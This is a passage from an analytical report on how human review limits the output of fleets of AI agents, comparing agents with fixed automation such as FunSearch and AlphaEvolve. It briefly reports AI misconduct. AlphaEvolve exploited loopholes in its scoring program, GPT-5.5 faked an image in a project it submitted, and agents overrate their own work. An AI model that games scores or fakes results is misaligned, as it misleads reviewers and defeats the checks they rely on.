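But Lean confirms only that a proof establishes the formal statement, which may not mean what the mathematician intended. Chen and colleagues cite an audit in which only about 43% of proved statements were faithful to the original. The Fermat runs largely avoided this problem because the final theorem is one line that people can check for themselves. A mistaken intermediate statement could waste an agent's time but couldn't make the final proof wrong. For a textbook with 340 separate targets, however, somebody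 has to compare each one with the original.

The work also divided cleanly, either naturally or because someone had found a way to split it. *Long-running Claude for scientific computing* (Mishra-Sharma, 2026) recommends similar conditions for scientific projects that run for days: a clear goal, a reliable test of correctness and a lasting record of progress. In the Fermat runs, the record was the graph or the database. Carlini's agents kept progress files and read them at the start of each new session.

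Finally, most of these fleets were reproducing something that already existed. The Fermat agents followed a published proof, and Buzzard thinks the result adds nothing mathematically to that proof. Meta's agents worked from a textbook with complete proofs, and Carlini's agents could compare their compiler with GCC. An existing answer gives a fleet a plan for dividing the work and a standard for judging it. A team inventing a new product would have to create both, and probably revise them as it learned what its customers wanted.

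## Reviewing the finished work

Even when a fleet runs unattended, somebody has to decide whether to accept its work. Accepted output per day is therefore the smaller of what the fleet produces and what reviewers can pass. If the programmer's agents make 40 code changes overnight and each takes 20 minutes to review, she starts the day with 13.3 hours of reviewing. She can review 24 changes in eight hours if she does nothing else, so her backlog grows by 16 changes a day if the agents keep up this pace. With twice as many agents, it would grow by 56 a day.

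She won't accept everything she reads. Let F be the number of changes the fleet finishes in a day, H the time she has for reviewing, v the time per review and a the share she accepts. Then

accepted per day = a × min(F, H/v)

If she accepts half, she ends up with 12 changes a day, although the fleet made 20 that she would have accepted.

This limit can remove much of the autonomy premium. Suppose she spends four hours a day answering gated agents and four hours reviewing 12 of their finished changes. Without the gates, she can spend all eight hours reviewing 24 changes, which doubles her accepted output. A fleet that finishes more than 24 changes a day would not increase it further.

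### Attention per accepted item

Dividing the review time by the acceptance rate gives the attention needed per accepted item, v/a. The Remote Labor Index shows how much the acceptance rate matters. It tests AI agents on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and human evaluators judge whether each result is at least as good as a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent passed on 2.5% of projects when the index came out, and that Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

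| Agent | Share accepted | Attention per accepted project, at 20 minutes per review |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent at the index's release | 2.5% | 13.3 hours |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 2.1 hours |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 48 minutes |

A client would probably need more than 20 minutes to check a set of architectural drawings, but the proportions are the same for any review time. When the acceptance rate rose from 2.5% to 41.3%, the attention needed per accepted project fell to about a sixteenth. Raising the rate from 41.3% to 100% could only reduce it by a further factor of 2.4, so from here on, shorter reviews matter about as much as better agents.

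The formula also covers work she sends back for revision, if every new version needs a full review and has the same chance of passing. In practice, a second version is often quicker to read, but she also has to write the comments. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-generated code went through 11.8% more rounds of human review than human-written code.

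Delegating a job saves an engineer time only if the review time divided by the share of results she accepts (v/a) is less than the time she would need to do the job herself. If each review takes 20 minutes, a one-hour job is worth delegating only if she accepts more than a third of the results. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), 18% of the 67 engineers who described how they lost time with agents named checking the output, which sometimes took more time than the agent had saved.

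Larger jobs can make better use of a reviewer's time. On the Remote Labor Index, the acceptance rate doesn't fall as projects get longer. If a project twice as long takes less than twice as long to review, the reviewer gets more accepted work from each hour of reviewing. This is less true of coding, where agents fail more often on longer tasks.

### What companies' records show

Companies that sell software for measuring engineering teams report long delays in review. Faros' *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026) draws on two years of data from 22,000 developers and compares each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest use. In the high-use quarters, developers merged 31.3% more pull requests without review. Faros' *AI is making engineers faster. So why does everything feel slower?* adds that the median time to a first review rose by 156.6% and the median time in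 review by 441.5%.

But Faros reported only measures that correlated significantly with AI use, so its figures leave out anything that stayed the same. Agents opened fewer than 1% of the pull requests on their own, so the figures mostly describe people who code with AI tools and provide little evidence about unattended fleets.

LinearB's *2026 Software Engineering Benchmarks Report* (2026) separates out the pull requests that agents opened. It uses 2025 data on 8.1 million pull requests from 4,800 teams.

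| | Opened by agents | Written without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Wait before a review starts (75th percentile) | 17.6 hours | 3.4 hours |
| Time from the start of review to merging (75th percentile) | 6.4 hours | 4.2 hours |
| Lines of code (75th percentile) | 293 | 157 |
| Share merged within 30 days | 32.7% | 84.4% |

These are elapsed times, so a review that lasted 6.4 hours may have involved only 20 minutes of reading. Most of the extra delay comes before anyone opens the request. LinearB suggests that an agent's request often has no owner to push for it, and that teams tend to give agents low-priority work, so the long waits may reflect a lack of interest as much as a shortage of reviewers.

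*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence from a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The study followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026 and compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI. The company reached its goal in the tenth month. By then, each reviewer was handling about twice as many pull requests as before. Automated reviewers covered more pull requests than people did, and people increasingly approved changes without comment.

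So output doubled despite a shortage of reviewers. The company seems to have lowered v in the formula and given part of the reviewing to software. It may have done so without accepting worse code, since developers reversed or repaired merged changes no more often than before. But those counts include only the faults that somebody noticed. The company also placed no limits on its developers' use of AI, and He and colleagues regard its results as an upper bound for the industry.

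On public GitHub projects, people often merge agents' changes quickly. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) found that 57.7% of merged agent pull requests were merged within six minutes, which leaves little time for reading. Merged requests that drew a review or comment took a median of 2.2 hours. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) also found that agents' requests were merged faster on average than human ones, although four of the five agents it studied drew more comments.

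Two facts help reconcile these findings with LinearB's. Merge times leave out requests that nobody merged. Also, the owner of a small public project can merge an agent's change immediately, whereas companies often require a colleague's approval.

It is also unclear whether people are reviewing agents' work less over time. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that the share of merged agent requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, roughly the rate for human requests. Yu and colleagues had found that individual reviewers were becoming more lenient. However, for 40.1% of the agents' requests, the only person who examined the request was the developer who had started the agent. Whether agents' code gets more or less independent review than people's depends on whether that developer counts as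 a reviewer or as the author.

### Work that passes its tests

Automatic tests would spare reviewers most of this work if passing them meant a change was good enough. METR examined this in *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects, with tests for judging solutions. Four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, reviewed 296 agent-written changes for METR without being told the source. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged, and accepted 68% of these.

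With an adjustment for that baseline, the maintainers would have merged roughly half of the agents' changes that passed the tests. Without it, they would have merged between a third and a half, so a maintainer would have to review two or three passing changes for each one accepted. Some of the rejected changes failed to solve the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions.

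Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of about 50 minutes on these problems when judged by the tests, but only about eight minutes when judged by the maintainers. METR warns that the agents had only one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise their work, so better instructions might close much of the gap. The study also included no models released after 2025.

More recent models still fall well short of this standard on FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether a change is good enough to merge into a real project. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports scores of 49.1% for Fable 5.2, 42.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 41.1% for Gemini 4 Carbon. The problems differ from METR's, so the scores can't be compared to measure how much models have improved since.

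Review can also cost far more than the agents do. At its high setting, Fable 5.2 costs an average of $6.72 per attempt on FrontierCode. If an engineer costs $90 an hour, a 20-minute review costs $30. If reviewers accept half of the changes, each accepted change costs about $73, including $60 for review, so making the agents free would lower the total by less than a fifth.

### Twice as many papers

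Academic conferences face the same limit. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions for each of its 2025 and 2026 editions. The public list for 2027 has 1,665. Its programme committee has 99 members, so there are about 17 papers per member. With 800 submissions, the same committee would have about eight per member.

STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* predicted 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, or more without new rules. It attributed the problem to AI tools, which make it much easier to produce papers on important open questions without understanding them. The list of papers doesn't show how many depended on AI, but submissions to two other theoretical computer science conferences, SODA and ITCS, also rose by 50% and 66% in a year.

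STOC now allows each author at most five submissions. This stops one person with many agents from submitting fifty papers, but it doesn't limit the number of authors, and total submissions still doubled. Each paper also needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which an author explains the work. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits. A talk is much quicker to judge than a long proof, so the rule saves reviewers time at the risk of rejecting good papers by poor speakers. Reviewers may also use language models to check correctness, though the committee expects them to evaluate the work themselves.

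ICLR, a machine learning conference with 60,000 submissions for 2027, ties the number of papers to the supply of reviewers. Each author may submit only one paper on which no author is qualified to review for the conference, so most additional papers come with a potential reviewer. About 20% of 2026 submissions had no qualified author. A software team could similarly ask anyone who runs a fleet of agents to review as many changes as the fleet submits, which would limit each fleet's output to what its owner can review.

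### When a machine can check the result

When a machine can check the result, review time hardly grows with output. A person has to check only the specification, which states what the result must achieve. For the Fermat proof, the specification was a single line. If the programmer needs two hours to check a specification, and a machine can reliably test every change against it, her review takes two hours whether there are 40 changes or 400. Reviewing the changes herself would take 13.3 hours for 40 and 133 hours for 400.

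Few kinds of work allow this completely.

| Kind of work | What a machine can establish | What a person still has to check | How review grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proofs | Every step follows | The formal statement means what the mathematician intended | With the number of separate theorems, whatever the length of the proofs |
| Measured performance | The score improved | The score reflects the real goal, and the gain holds up elsewhere | With the number of improvements kept |
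| Software with tests | The tested cases work | Design, readability and untested cases | With the number of changes that pass |
| Open-ended work | Very little | Nearly everything | In proportion to output |

Measuring performance saves a reviewer almost as much work as formal proof does, because they have to examine only the changes that survive. In Karpathy's run, 20 out of 700 changes survived.

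Tests save less, because a person still has to read every change that passes. Suppose the programmer spends 20 minutes reading each change, 20 of her 40 changes are good, and the tests catch ten of the bad ones. She reads 30 changes to accept 20, so attention per accepted change falls from 40 minutes to 30. If the tests caught every bad change, it would fall to 20 minutes, but it couldn't fall further until she trusted the tests enough to stop reading.

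Open-ended work is among the hardest to review. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models regular tasks from their own research organisation, Epoch AI, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The best two models scored an average of 65% against the organisation's standards, and grading them took more work than most benchmarks do. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met Epoch's standard for employees. A score of 65% can overstate how close a research plan is to being accepted, because someone may have to read all of it to find what is wrong.

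Reviewing a single piece of work can involve both automated checks and human judgment. A proof checker could confirm the theorems in a STOC paper once someone had formalised them, but the committee would still have to decide which theorems were important.

### AI reviewers

If people could rely on AI reviewers, the limit would largely disappear, since a team can add reviewers as easily as it adds agents. Some evidence favours them. At the company that He and colleagues studied, faults didn't visibly increase as automated review expanded. The Center for AI Safety found that agents tend to be too optimistic about their own work, and that adding a critic improved the results. The critic is a separate agent that opens the files, compares them with the client's brief and sends the work back until it finds nothing to correct or the budget runs out.

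But a reviewer may make the same mistakes as the author, especially if both use similar models. Suppose a fleet produces 20 bad changes. If each AI reviewer misses a fifth of them, and the reviewers' errors are independent, three reviewers together catch nearly all of them. If instead the reviewers all share a blind spot that hides five of the changes, those five get through however many reviewers there are.

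| AI reviewers | Bad changes left, independent errors | Bad changes left, shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 8 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 5.6 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 5.1 |

An automated judge for the Remote Labor Index had a similar problem. The Center for AI Safety adjusted it until it accepted about 3% of earlier models' projects, as human evaluators had. It then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, while human evaluators accepted 6.3% and 8.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom design. Detecting the fake required opening the 3D model, and current agents are weak at operating the software for that, whether they are doing the work or judging it.

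Even this judge could save a person a lot of time as a first filter. The human evaluators accepted one Opus 4.8 project in 12, so at 20 minutes per review, a person would spend four hours for each accepted project. If the 18.8% of projects that the judge accepted included all the good ones, a person who reviewed only that 18.8% would accept 44% of them and spend 45 minutes for each accepted project. The real saving would be smaller, because the judge presumably rejects some good work.

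AI review alone has had poorer results on GitHub. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) examined 3,109 pull requests and found that projects merged 45.2% of those reviewed only by AI and 68.4% of those reviewed only by people. Some of that difference may be because people don't bother to review changes they don't want. The paper also examined 98 requests that had only AI reviewers and were closed without merging. In about 60% of them, at most 30% of the comments were useful.

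Human review also spreads knowledge of the code through a team, which an AI reviewer doesn't do. If the programmer leaves reviewing to AI for six months, the next change that needs her judgement may take her much longer than 20 minutes.

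## Whether unattended parallel work needs agents or only automation

A conventional program can also run hundreds of jobs at once overnight, and it leaves somebody just as many results to review in the morning. If such a program can do the programmer's work, she gets the parallel jobs and the extra hours without an agent. Part of the autonomy premium may therefore come from removing the person rather than from letting a model decide what to do next.

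In automation, a program written in advance determines the order of the steps, whereas an agent is a model that chooses its next action. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* makes the same distinction between workflows, where code sets the path, and agents, where the model directs its own process. Automation can still use a language model. A program that sends each customer complaint to a model for a summary and then files the summary is automation, because the model doesn't choose the next step. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a fixed workflow can include branches and retries if the developers wrote them beforehand.

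### Overnight work before agents

Software teams have long had computers rebuild and test their whole product every night. Scientists run parameter sweeps, in which a cluster of computers repeats one simulation with hundreds of settings. Some factories make parts overnight with nobody on the floor. None of this work stops for approval, so human attention doesn't limit how much of it runs at once.

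Calls to a language model fit the same pattern. Suppose a company wants a model to classify a million documents, each call takes five seconds, and the provider allows 100 calls at a time. A loop of a few lines can run the job in about 14 hours, starting when the staff go home and finishing before they return.

### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

Automation of this kind has also produced discoveries. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, put a fixed loop around a language model and found new results in mathematics. Their system, FunSearch, needs a program that scores candidate solutions and a starting program, which can be trivial. It works better if the user also writes a skeleton containing the routine parts, so that the model has to rewrite only the one function that matters. The loop then repeats four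 steps:

1. Pick two earlier programs from a database, favouring short ones with high scores.
2. Show them to the model in order of score and ask for the next version.
3. Run the new program, and discard it if it fails, takes too long or gives an invalid answer.
4. Store the program with its score if it survives.

The database is divided into separate populations, called islands, to keep the search from settling on one idea too early. Every four hours, the loop empties the worse half of the islands and restarts each with the best program from a surviving island. A typical run used 15 processes to generate programs and 150 to score them, and it took about a million generated programs to reach the results. The model did not select which programs to build on or keep.

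One problem was to find the largest cap set, a set of points on a grid with three values per coordinate in which no three points lie on a line. In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a set of 512 points, larger than any known before. Four of 140 runs found it. At that rate, a single run has about a 3% chance of success, and it takes 104 runs to have a 95% chance of at least one success. The discovery depended on running many searches, which a fixed program could launch.

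FunSearch also produced a better rule for bin packing, where items arrive one at a time and must go into as few bins of a fixed size as possible. A common rule, best fit, puts each item in the fullest bin that has room. The table gives the percentage of bins used beyond a theoretical minimum.

| Test set | First bin with room | Best fit | FunSearch's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard benchmark, smallest problems | 6.42% | 5.81% | 5.30% |
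| Standard benchmark, largest problems | 5.23% | 4.94% | 2.47% |
| Simulated, 5,000 items | 4.23% | 3.98% | 0.68% |
| Simulated, 100,000 items | 4.00% | 3.79% | 0.03% |

The new rule uses the fullest bin only when the item fits very tightly. Otherwise it usually picks a bin with more space, which avoids leaving small gaps that nothing will ever fill.

People contributed between FunSearch runs. The researchers read one of the evolved programs for a problem related to cap sets and noticed a symmetry that nobody had asked for. They restricted the next search to symmetric solutions, which raised the lower bound from 2.2184 to 2.2202. The best bound before FunSearch was 2.2180, so most of the improvement came after a person had read the code.

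Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a more powerful successor to FunSearch, which evolved a single function of up to 20 lines. AlphaEvolve can evolve whole files of several hundred lines and needs thousands of samples instead of millions. Google DeepMind calls it an agent, but a fixed loop still chooses the parent programs, scores the new ones and keeps the best, so it is mostly automation in the sense used here.

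AlphaEvolve found a scheduling rule that recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing capacity worldwide. It also made an important routine in the Gemini models 23% faster, which cut their training time by 1%. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's 1969 method needs. On more than 50 open problems, it matched the best known solution about 75% of the time and improved on it 20% of the time.

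Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. They usually had it evolve programs that search for a solution, and gave each program a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best solution so far. One slow call to the model could lead to millions of quick trials. On one fairly simple problem, the cheapest way to beat the published result was to run a small model many times, for a few dollars in total.

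Setting up a problem took them at most a few hours on average, but the quality of the setup mattered a lot. AlphaEvolve sometimes exploited loopholes in the scoring program, and it always did much better when the user was an expert on the problem. In one case it found only inferior constructions until the researchers told it that a certain better size was possible. It improved immediately and eventually reached that size. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months refining their goals and scoring for AlphaEvolve. A first version may take only hours, but its results can reveal constraints the experts forgot to state. The loop runs unattended because people have done much of their thinking beforehand.

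Others have since built similar systems. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks. With equal budgets, it also beat two other open-source systems, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, on six of nine problems. AlphaEvolve has been generally available to Google's cloud customers since July 2026, according to Nawalgaria, a product manager at Google. Its uses have spread beyond mathematics. Hong, in *Google DeepMind releases one year results for AlphaEvolve*, reports that it cut errors in detecting DNA variants by 30%.

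### What happens off the planned path

Suppose the programmer's shop receives 10,000 supplier invoices, and a fixed pipeline reads each one, extracts the total and enters it in the accounts. One invoice is password-protected, and the password is in the supplier's email. The pipeline has no step for passwords, so it can only reject the file. An agent could search the email for the password, open the invoice and enter the total.

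Agents add the ability to handle situations that nobody foresaw. Anthropic's later guide, *Building Effective AI Agents*, similarly credits agents with recovering from errors and adapting to intermediate results. *Agent-Orchestration in Autonomous Chip Design* (2026) argues that predefined steps suit only tasks for which people can list every possible path, and that complex chip design has far too many paths to list.

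Georgiev and colleagues encountered such a branch when they used two other AI systems to check AlphaEvolve's constructions. Deep Think was supposed to prove that a construction worked, and AlphaProof was supposed to translate the proof into Lean. This process worked for a problem in three dimensions. In four dimensions, the proof was too hard for AlphaProof, so the researchers had to check it by hand.

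Exceptions like these needn't take much human time. If 1% of the 10,000 invoices need a person for three minutes each, they take 300 minutes, or five hours. In general,

human time = setup time + items × exception rate × minutes per exception

The pipeline has to set each exception aside and continue. If it stopped at every exception, it would process only about 100 invoices on average before waiting for somebody, and it would be idle for most of the night, like a gated agent.

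If each invoice takes a minute of computer time, the pipeline needs a person for three minutes in every 100. Not counting setup, one person could keep about 33 copies running, compared with five of the gated agents in the earlier example.

| Exception rate | Human time for 10,000 invoices | Copies one person can keep running |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 30 minutes | 333 |
| 1% | 5 hours | 33 |
| 10% | 50 hours | 3.3 |

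At a 10% exception rate, the pipeline needs more attention than the gated agents did. The table also includes only the exceptions that the pipeline detects. If it reads a total in the wrong currency and enters it without raising an exception, nobody spends three minutes on it and the accounts are wrong.

### When an agent is worth its cost

Agents usually cost more per item than fixed programs. *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance* (2026) compared the two on the same healthcare portal. The scripted program cost $0.030 per report and the agent $0.187. Paying the extra $0.157 on every item makes sense only if the agent saves enough human time on the exceptions:

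exception rate × share the agent resolves × cost of a person's time per exception > extra cost per item

Suppose a clerk earns $30 an hour, so a three-minute exception costs $1.50, and the agent can resolve 80% of exceptions. Using the agent for every item saves money only if more than 13% of items are exceptions. If the company runs the script first and gives the agent only the items the script rejects, it saves money at any exception rate, because the agent costs $0.187 per rejected item and saves an average of $1.20 of the clerk's time.

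| Arrangement for 10,000 items | Cost with 1% exceptions | Cost with 20% exceptions | Human time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script, with a clerk for exceptions | $450 | $3,300 | 5 or 100 hours |
| Agent for every item | $1,900 | $2,470 | 1 or 20 hours |
| Script, then agent, then clerk | $349 | $1,274 | 1 or 20 hours |

An awkward item would probably cost more than the agent's average, but the cost could rise sixfold before the combined arrangement stopped being worthwhile.

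The calculation changes when the work is varied, because each kind of task needs its own script. If a script takes a programmer eight hours at $90 an hour, and instructions for an agent take ten minutes, the script costs $705 more to set up. The script saves $0.157 per item, so it recovers the extra cost after about 4,500 items of the same kind. For 10,000 items of one kind, the script is clearly better. For 100 kinds with 100 items each, the scripts would take 800 hours to write and the instructions less than 17.

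An automatic check is also important, because an agent that doesn't stop at an exception may handle it wrongly. If 5% of exceptions end in an unnoticed mistake that costs $50 to fix, the average loss is $2.50 per exception, more than the clerk would have cost. A check that caught nine in ten of those mistakes would reduce the loss to about $0.25, and the agent would again be worth using.

But a good automatic score can also make an agent unnecessary. FunSearch could generate a million programs, nearly all useless, because scoring them took no human time. Romera-Paredes and colleagues list three conditions for this approach: a fast scoring program, a score that shows degrees of improvement, and a part of the solution that the model can evolve separately. They wrote that theorem proving fell outside this scope because it is unclear how to score a proof that is nearly right. The Fermat agents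 had to find smaller statements to prove, and in a fixed loop a person would have to make that kind of choice.

### Tests on the same tasks

In the healthcare experiment, the script and the agent were equally reliable, but the script took 16 seconds per patient and the agent took 207. In a 16-hour night, one copy of the script could process about 3,580 patients and one agent about 280. However, the portal was stable, and the researchers did not fully test changing interfaces, where an agent should have its greatest advantage.

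*Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems* (2026) compared fixed workflows with a ReAct agent, which alternates between reasoning and acting, across several benchmarks. Both had the same tools. The workflows were usually more accurate and on average cost less than half as much. But engineers had tuned the workflows by hand on sample tasks, while the agent had a default prompt, so the result partly reflects the engineers' work. A fairer test would give both the same preparation, model and tools. *Do More Agents Help?* (2026) sets out a similar protocol for comparing single agents with teams that keeps the model, tools, step limits and scoring the same.

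*Agentic Environment Engineering* cites a similar result in software repair. A system called Agentless, which follows the same three steps every time (locate the bug, repair it, validate the repair), did better than agents that planned their own steps. But Agentless dates from 2024, and models have since become much better at choosing what to do.

In all three comparisons, the engineers knew the general form of the tasks in advance. The comparisons are good evidence that an agent is often a waste of money on such tasks. How widely this result applies depends on how often ordinary work departs from the expected form, and the comparisons provide little information about that.

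### Drexler, Anthropic and Gwern

Anthropic advises finding the simplest solution that works and adding complexity only when it demonstrably improves the results. It recommends agents for open-ended problems where nobody can predict the number of steps or write down a fixed path, and warns that they cost more and that their errors can compound. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* still gave much the same advice in June 2026, recommending starting with workflows and moving to agents only when the task requires it.

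In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) expects advanced AI to consist of many services, each focused on a task, including one that develops new services. Drexler sees no compelling practical reason to combine every ability in one general agent that modifies itself, because people value AI for the tasks it does, such as driving a car or designing a spacecraft, and no single task needs every ability. Drexler accepts agents with limited tasks as useful services, so the argument is not an objection to today's coding agents.

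Drexler also distinguishes three roles for people. Participation means acting inside a process, which can delay it. Guidance means setting goals and assessing results, and monitoring means watching for trouble in order to intervene. Guidance and monitoring don't have to hold up the work. In this report's terms, participation can be a gate. The FunSearch researchers who read the code and narrowed the next search were giving guidance. Drexler applies this distinction mainly to basic research on AI technology, but expects many practical applications to need extensive human involvement.

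The essayist Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will outcompete tool AIs, which only give information and leave people to approve and carry out every action. His economic argument is that people slow the system down. If a person accounts for half of the delay in each trading decision, then by Amdahl's law no improvement to the software can make trading more than twice as fast. As AI improves, the person accounts for a larger share of the remaining delay, and it may be worth replacing them even with an AI that is worse in other respects. Branwen also argues that users want results more than advice, such as reaching a destination rather than getting good directions to it.

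This is a strong argument for removing gates, but it doesn't show that the replacement has to be an agent. A trading program with fixed rules and a pipeline that processes invoices overnight also run without waiting for anyone. Drexler partly agrees about speed, and expects AI to take over decisions in missile defence and trading, where a slow response loses. For long-term strategy, though, Drexler thinks people will have time to choose among options that AI suggests.

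Gwern's second argument supports agency more directly. A system that can choose which data to collect, what to examine closely and when to stop will learn more from the same effort than one that follows a fixed plan. For example, a medical trial that checks its results as they come in can often end with a fraction of the patients a fixed trial would need. In principle, an agent should also never do worse than a tool, because it can do anything a tool can, including choosing to take no action.

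The principle leaves out cost, and the healthcare agent cost six times as much as the script while doing only as well. A fixed program can also adapt in limited ways. FunSearch's rule for choosing parent programs directs effort to whatever is working, and the conventional search programs that Ferreira and colleagues tested were competitive with an agent built on a small model. But in both cases people had defined in advance what the program could vary. Gwern's argument is strongest where nobody can define this in advance, because a system that has learned only from routine cases may fail badly on an unusual one.

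The disagreement therefore depends largely on how much valuable work has steps people can foresee. Better models could strengthen the case for agents, because they handle surprises better, or the case for automation, because they make it easier to write a fixed program for each new kind of task.

### Agents inside fixed loops

Many systems combine the two, so it is more useful to ask which decisions each part makes.

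| System | What the fixed part settles | What the model chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying a million documents | Every step | The label for each document |
| FunSearch | Which programs to build on and which to keep | The text of one new function |
| Karpathy's overnight experiments | The length of each trial and the rule for keeping a change | What to change next |
| Script with an agent for exceptions | The usual path | What to do when an item leaves that path |
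| The Fermat fleets | Whether a proof is valid | How to divide the work and what to prove next |

The fixed cycle in Karpathy's arrangement limits how much a bad choice can waste, but the agent has more freedom than the model in FunSearch because it can decide what to try after a failure. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) describes a system between these two, which adds a research step to a loop like AlphaEvolve's.

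An agent can also manage a fixed program from outside. If 1% of the million documents caused an exception, a person who spent three minutes on each of the 10,000 failures would need 500 hours. An agent could sort the failures by cause, repair the program and run it again. If it found 20 causes and needed a three-minute decision from a person about each, those decisions would take one hour.

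## Task length, number of agents and running hours compared

The programmer's five gated agents do about 143 agent-hours in a 40-hour week. The table compares the three possible sources of the autonomy premium with this baseline, removing one limit at a time.

| Arrangement | Agent-hours a week | Gain over the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| Five gated agents in office hours | 143 | |
| Five agents without gates in office hours | 200 | 1.4 times |
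| Five agents without gates, day and night | 840 | 4.2 times |
| 100 agents without gates, day and night | 16,800 | 20 times |

The total gain is about 117 times, and most of it comes from the number of agents. That number contributes a factor of 20 only because the example goes up to 100 agents. Growing from five agents to 21 would gain only as much as running day and night. Beyond 21, the added agents contribute more than the added hours, as long as she can pay for the computing and find separate work for every agent.

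The other gains depend on removing the gates. With 100 gated agents, she would have got only 200 agent-hours, and the agents would have stopped soon after she went home.

These figures are agent-hours, and not all the work done in them will be accepted. Suppose the team accepts 80% of what the gated agents produce. Removing the gates in office hours is then worthwhile only if the acceptance rate stays above 57%. With agents working day and night, the break-even rate falls to 14% for five agents and 0.7% for 100. A large enough fleet can therefore be worthwhile even if the team rejects nearly all its work, but only if rejecting it takes almost no effort.

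### The same table with a reviewer

Rejected work takes a lot of time when a person has to review it. Suppose each agent-hour produces one code change, and a programmer needs 20 minutes to review each change and accepts half. With gates, she also spends 12 minutes per change answering requests, so she can handle 75 changes a week and accepts 37 or 38. Without gates, she can review 120 and accepts 60.

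The premium is now 1.6 times and stays there, because five agents working office hours already produce 200 changes, more than she can read. Adding night work and 95 more agents would only lengthen the backlog.

An automatic check can restore some of the larger gains. In Karpathy's overnight experiments, only one change in 35 passed the test. If she read only one result in 35, her 120 reviews would cover 4,200 agent-hours a week, or 25 agents running day and night.

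### Human time per task

Longer tasks can also let one person supervise more agents. Suppose briefing an agent and reviewing its result take 30 minutes in total, whatever the length of the task. One person can then keep two agents busy if each task takes an agent an hour, and 16 if each takes eight hours.

In a 40-hour week she can handle 80 tasks, whether they are short or long. The short tasks add up to 80 agent-hours of work and the long ones to 640. She could spread the 640 agent-hours over 16 agents running in office hours or about four running day and night. In this case, the gain comes from the longer tasks, and extra agents and extra hours are just two ways of using it.

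All of this assumes that review doesn't grow with the task. Let T be the hours an agent works on a task, b the hours of human time that every task needs, and v the hours of review for each hour of agent work. Then

agents one person can keep busy = T / (b + vT)

As tasks get longer, this approaches 1/v and can't pass it. The table compares several ways in which human time might grow.

| Human time per task | 1-hour tasks | 8-hour tasks | 40-hour tasks |
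|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes, whatever the length | 2 agents | 16 | 80 |
| 30 minutes times the square root of the hours | 2 | 5.7 | 13 |
| 10 minutes plus 20 minutes per hour of agent work | 2 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 30 minutes per hour of agent work | 2 | 2 | 2 |

If review time grows in proportion to the work, the gain from longer tasks vanishes. For someone who reads every line of code, review time grows at least that fast. Long and colleagues cite an estimate that agents write 140 to 200 lines of meaningful code a minute, while a focused person reads 20 to 40. At those rates, a minute of steady writing would take between three and a half and ten minutes to read. Agents also spend time running tests and looking through files, which narrows the gap, but the gain from long tasks still depends on people not reading everything.

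Longer tasks can also take longer to brief. *What it feels like to work with Mythos* (Mollick, 2026) describes Claude Fable working for up to a dozen hours on specifications several pages long. If such a specification took two hours to write and the result took an hour to review, one person could keep four agents busy on twelve-hour tasks. With 30 minutes of writing and review per task, that number would rise to 24.

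### Why the number of agents depends on task length

Task length helps make a large fleet possible, although the first table has no row for it. An agent can be left alone only for as long as it stays reliable, and one that needs human help every ten minutes is a gated agent whatever its settings.

Longer tasks also fail more often, so assigning the longest ones available may not be best. METR's success curve gives a rough estimate of this tradeoff. For the early version of Claude Mythos Preview, the time horizons were about 16 hours at 50% success and three hours at 80%, so the curve's steepness β is about 0.83. The last two columns below show the hours of accepted expert work per hour of a person's attention.

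| Task length for an expert | Chance of success | If each task takes 30 minutes of attention | If each expert-hour of work takes 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 91% | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 3 hours | 80% | 4.8 | 1.6 |
| 8 hours | 64% | 10 | 1.3 |
| 16 hours | 50% | 16 | 1.0 |
| 40 hours | 32% | 26 | 0.6 |

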